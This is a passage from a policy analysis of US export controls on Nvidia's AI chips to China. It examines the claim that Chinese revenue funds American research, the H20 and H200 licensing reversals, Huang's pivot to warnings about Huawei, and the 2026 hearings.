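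Some supporters of stricter controls share this worry. In Lawfare, a national security publication, they propose tax credits for the affected industries to offset what they call the controls' "effective tax on R&D". Such credits would make little difference to Nvidia, which already earns far more than it spends on research, but would matter more to firms that lose Chinese customers and can't replace them.

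## How the argument has figured in US decisions on AI chips

Since 2022, the US government has tightened its limits on AI chip exports, relaxed them and tightened them again. Chip companies warned about lost revenue before several of these decisions. Officials have mostly given other reasons for their decisions. Nvidia has increasingly relied on a different argument, that a closed Chinese market helps Huawei.

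### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Until 2022, US policy was compatible with the industry's argument. The government tried to keep China a few generations behind, which let American firms sell it older chips and spend the income on newer ones. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that approach for the most important technologies, including advanced chips, and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The October export rules followed three weeks later.

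By that standard, a sale that pays for American research can be a mistake if it helps China more than it helps the United States. Nvidia had told investors in August that new license requirements put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued more broadly in its comments on the rules that sales to China fund research, but the government kept the rules.

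The industry lobbied again in July 2023, when officials were considering tighter limits. The heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to meet senior officials. The association publicly asked the government to delay new limits until it had studied their effects with the industry. It warned that more restrictions would make US firms less competitive and undercut the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

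The Commerce Department tightened the rules that October anyway. In December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told an audience including chip executives that she knew they were losing revenue. She said national security mattered more than short-term revenue, but didn't answer the companies' argument that losing sales would hurt research in the long run.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. On the company's earnings call in May, Huang complained that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed to US industry", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story. But he stressed the harm to the US position against Chinese rivals: "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from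 US competition only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position."

The administration reversed itself in July and promised Nvidia licenses. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough of its weaker chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 would still help Chinese AI companies. In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

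The reversal earned Nvidia only about $60 million that fiscal year. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

### The H200 approval

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed chip purchases at a summit in South Korea in October 2025. In early December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington. That same week, he made his remark at CSIS about a "flywheel" of research money. This was the closest he came to making the research argument just before a decision.

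Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that 25 percent of the proceeds were to go to the US government. Trump said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

Opponents replied within days. In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) warned that China could get millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities" and asked for the evidence and analysis behind the decision. In a statement, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, agreed with Nvidia that competition in AI would depend on whose technology developers adopt, and criticized the administration for having no coherent strategy to win that competition (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

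Others questioned Nvidia's motives. Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that one senator said Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on selling technology to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked why Nvidia would favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the chips.

The administration defended the sales as controlled. In *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, a White House spokesman contrasted smuggled chips with chips exported to named users after security inspections. Nvidia said the number of chips sold to China would equal only a small percentage of the advanced AI chips already sold to US customers.

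In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the policy into a rule. The bureau would judge license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Sellers had to meet security conditions and show that the United States had enough supply. The rule also capped a chip's sales to China at half of its US sales.

The supply condition addresses Warren's complaint. It also supports the research argument, because a sale to China is more likely to add to Nvidia's revenue if American buyers already have all the chips they want. But the condition protects only American buyers, so a chip sent to China could still be one that a European customer would have bought.

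The government's 25 percent share reduces what Nvidia can spend. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Judging by its recent accounts, Nvidia spends about 6.5 cents of each extra dollar of revenue on research. At that rate, those sales would support about $156 million of research, while the government's share would be $600 million. A government that approved the sales mainly to support research would have had little reason to take so large a share.

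Some accounts link the decision to lobbying. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a statement on its website complaining that business executives seemed to have reshaped US policy for short-term profit. Neither attributes the change to the claim that Chinese sales pay for research.

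### From lost revenue to Huawei

The claim that controls would help Chinese chipmakers predates 2025. In May 2023, Huang told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they couldn't buy American ones, but he also stressed the size of the Chinese market and the damage that losing it would do to the US industry. By 2026, he was talking more about Huawei. In May of that year he told Fox Business that the company was "flourishing in our absence", had had a record year and was exporting its technology to compete with American firms.

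Huang developed the point in written remarks to two House committees on December 1, 2026. He argued that limits on American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he wrote, referring to the mobile network equipment in which Huawei became a world leader.

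A weakness of the comparison is that the North American telecommunications firms in Varas and Varadarajan's example declined after the dot-com crash, not because of US export controls on China.

Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later doesn't include the research argument. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) sets out three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models matter to American innovation. Huang doesn't mention Nvidia's research spending or its revenue from China. He mentions researchers once, as people whom open models can help.

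The omission is only weak evidence that Nvidia has abandoned the argument, because the hearing was about smuggling and oversight, and Huang left Huawei out of the statement too. The House remarks are better evidence, because there he defended sales to China, and in the reported passages he relied on Huawei's growth. One likely reason for the change is that Nvidia's profits now so far exceed its research budget that few people would believe it needed Chinese money for research.

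Revenue still matters in the newer argument, but the revenue is Huawei's. The argument depends on how much Huawei's progress owes to US policy.

Huang has also said that China already has "all the chips they need", which is hard to reconcile with a $50 billion Chinese market for Nvidia's chips. A Reuters review described in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, so Chinese buyers evidently still wanted them.

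### How long Chinese revenue would last

Blocked sales cost the industry less if China was about to replace the American products anyway. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* (2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that China's shift to domestic products began before the controls and went furthest where no controls applied.

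Allen supports this with sales data for toolmakers, the firms that make chipmaking machines. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, reported that its revenue from China rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024, despite the October 2022 rules. Chinese plants could no longer buy tools for the most advanced chips, but they bought many more for older ones. Some of these purchases were stockpiling, which brings sales forward and can reduce them later.

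China was also paying to build up its own chip industry long before 2022. Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that Beijing had put an estimated $145 billion into the industry since 2014. That is roughly $12 billion a year, more than three times what Chinese firms could spend on research if they took half of all US chip sales in China. State money therefore seems to matter more to Chinese firms than sales taken from US companies, even though much of it goes to factories rather than research.

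Other work from CSIS, including *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), finds that the controls sped up localization. Chinese companies that fear losing a supplier have a reason to try a domestic product even when it is worse, and their orders help its maker improve. Pottinger testified that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. That also fits this view, though he took the money as a sign of frustration that China was falling further behind in computing power.

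The two views differ most on how much revenue the controls cost. Suppose Chinese customers buy $10 billion of an American product a year, and their purchases would fall steadily to zero even without controls. If that decline would take five years, an immediate ban costs about $25 billion in sales. If it would take fifteen, the ban costs about $75 billion. At 6.5 cents of research per dollar of sales, research spending falls by $1.6 billion in the first case and $4.9 billion in the second.

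If Allen is right, something like the shorter period applies, at least where Chinese products are already good. American firms would be basing research budgets on income that Beijing intends to end. If the controls sped up localization, the loss is larger and includes sales of products no rule covers. But lifting the controls would then recover only part of it, because Chinese firms would keep the products and customers they had gained in the meantime.

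Both effects could be real. A Chinese factory can replace a simple cleaning machine much sooner than an AI company can replace the H200, so the answer probably differs by product. Allen's evidence about toolmakers may therefore have little bearing on Nvidia's market.

China's own limits on Nvidia chips complicate the estimate further. In an August 2026 filing, Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s that its US licenses covered. Shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of the fiscal year. US controls did not directly cause the loss of those sales, but they may have contributed to it, because a government that has seen the United States ban a chip and then allow it again has good reason not to depend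 on future US chips.

Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. At that pace, a year's sales would come to less than $10 billion, a fifth of the market Huang describes.

### The position in December 2026

Nvidia itself stopped the sales in November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China but, according to Reuters, gave no reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

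Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned the week before over his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days, at Trump's urging. Huang says he gave her no confidential information and did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. As of December 2, nobody had established that any diversion took place, according to EconoTimes.

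The suspicions led to the hearings. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), three Republican committee chairmen said they wanted to hear about a "potential breach of our national security". Huang's closed interview took place on December 1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reported that he could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much revenue those sales had brought in.

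In their opening statements at the public Senate hearing, both parties treated revenue as a suspect motive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that profit would never come before patriotism. Warren said that Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him. These remarks set revenue against security, whereas the association argues that revenue supports security by paying for research.

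The administration had already moved to close another route to American chips with a November rule targeting Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to use controlled chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Sellers also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when selling to qualifying American-owned buyers. Sales lost to this rule may not show up in Nvidia's figures for China because of how the company assigns revenue to countries.

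Congress may tighten the controls further. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the House has passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for AI chip sales to China.

Officials remain divided. Some in the administration support Huang's case for selling to China, but Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, which "has to be sustained". The same month, Feith (2026) argued before the Banking Committee for stronger rules and enforcement, citing recent reports suggesting that vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had already reached China.

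Among AI companies, Anthropic has taken the clearest position against Nvidia's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese AI developers for customers and with other buyers for chips. In a January essay, Amodei rejected the hope of getting China "addicted" to American chips. He expects China to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but to take many years to do it. Nvidia could still earn money in China during those years, but Amodei thinks American chips would give China "a big boost" in the meantime.
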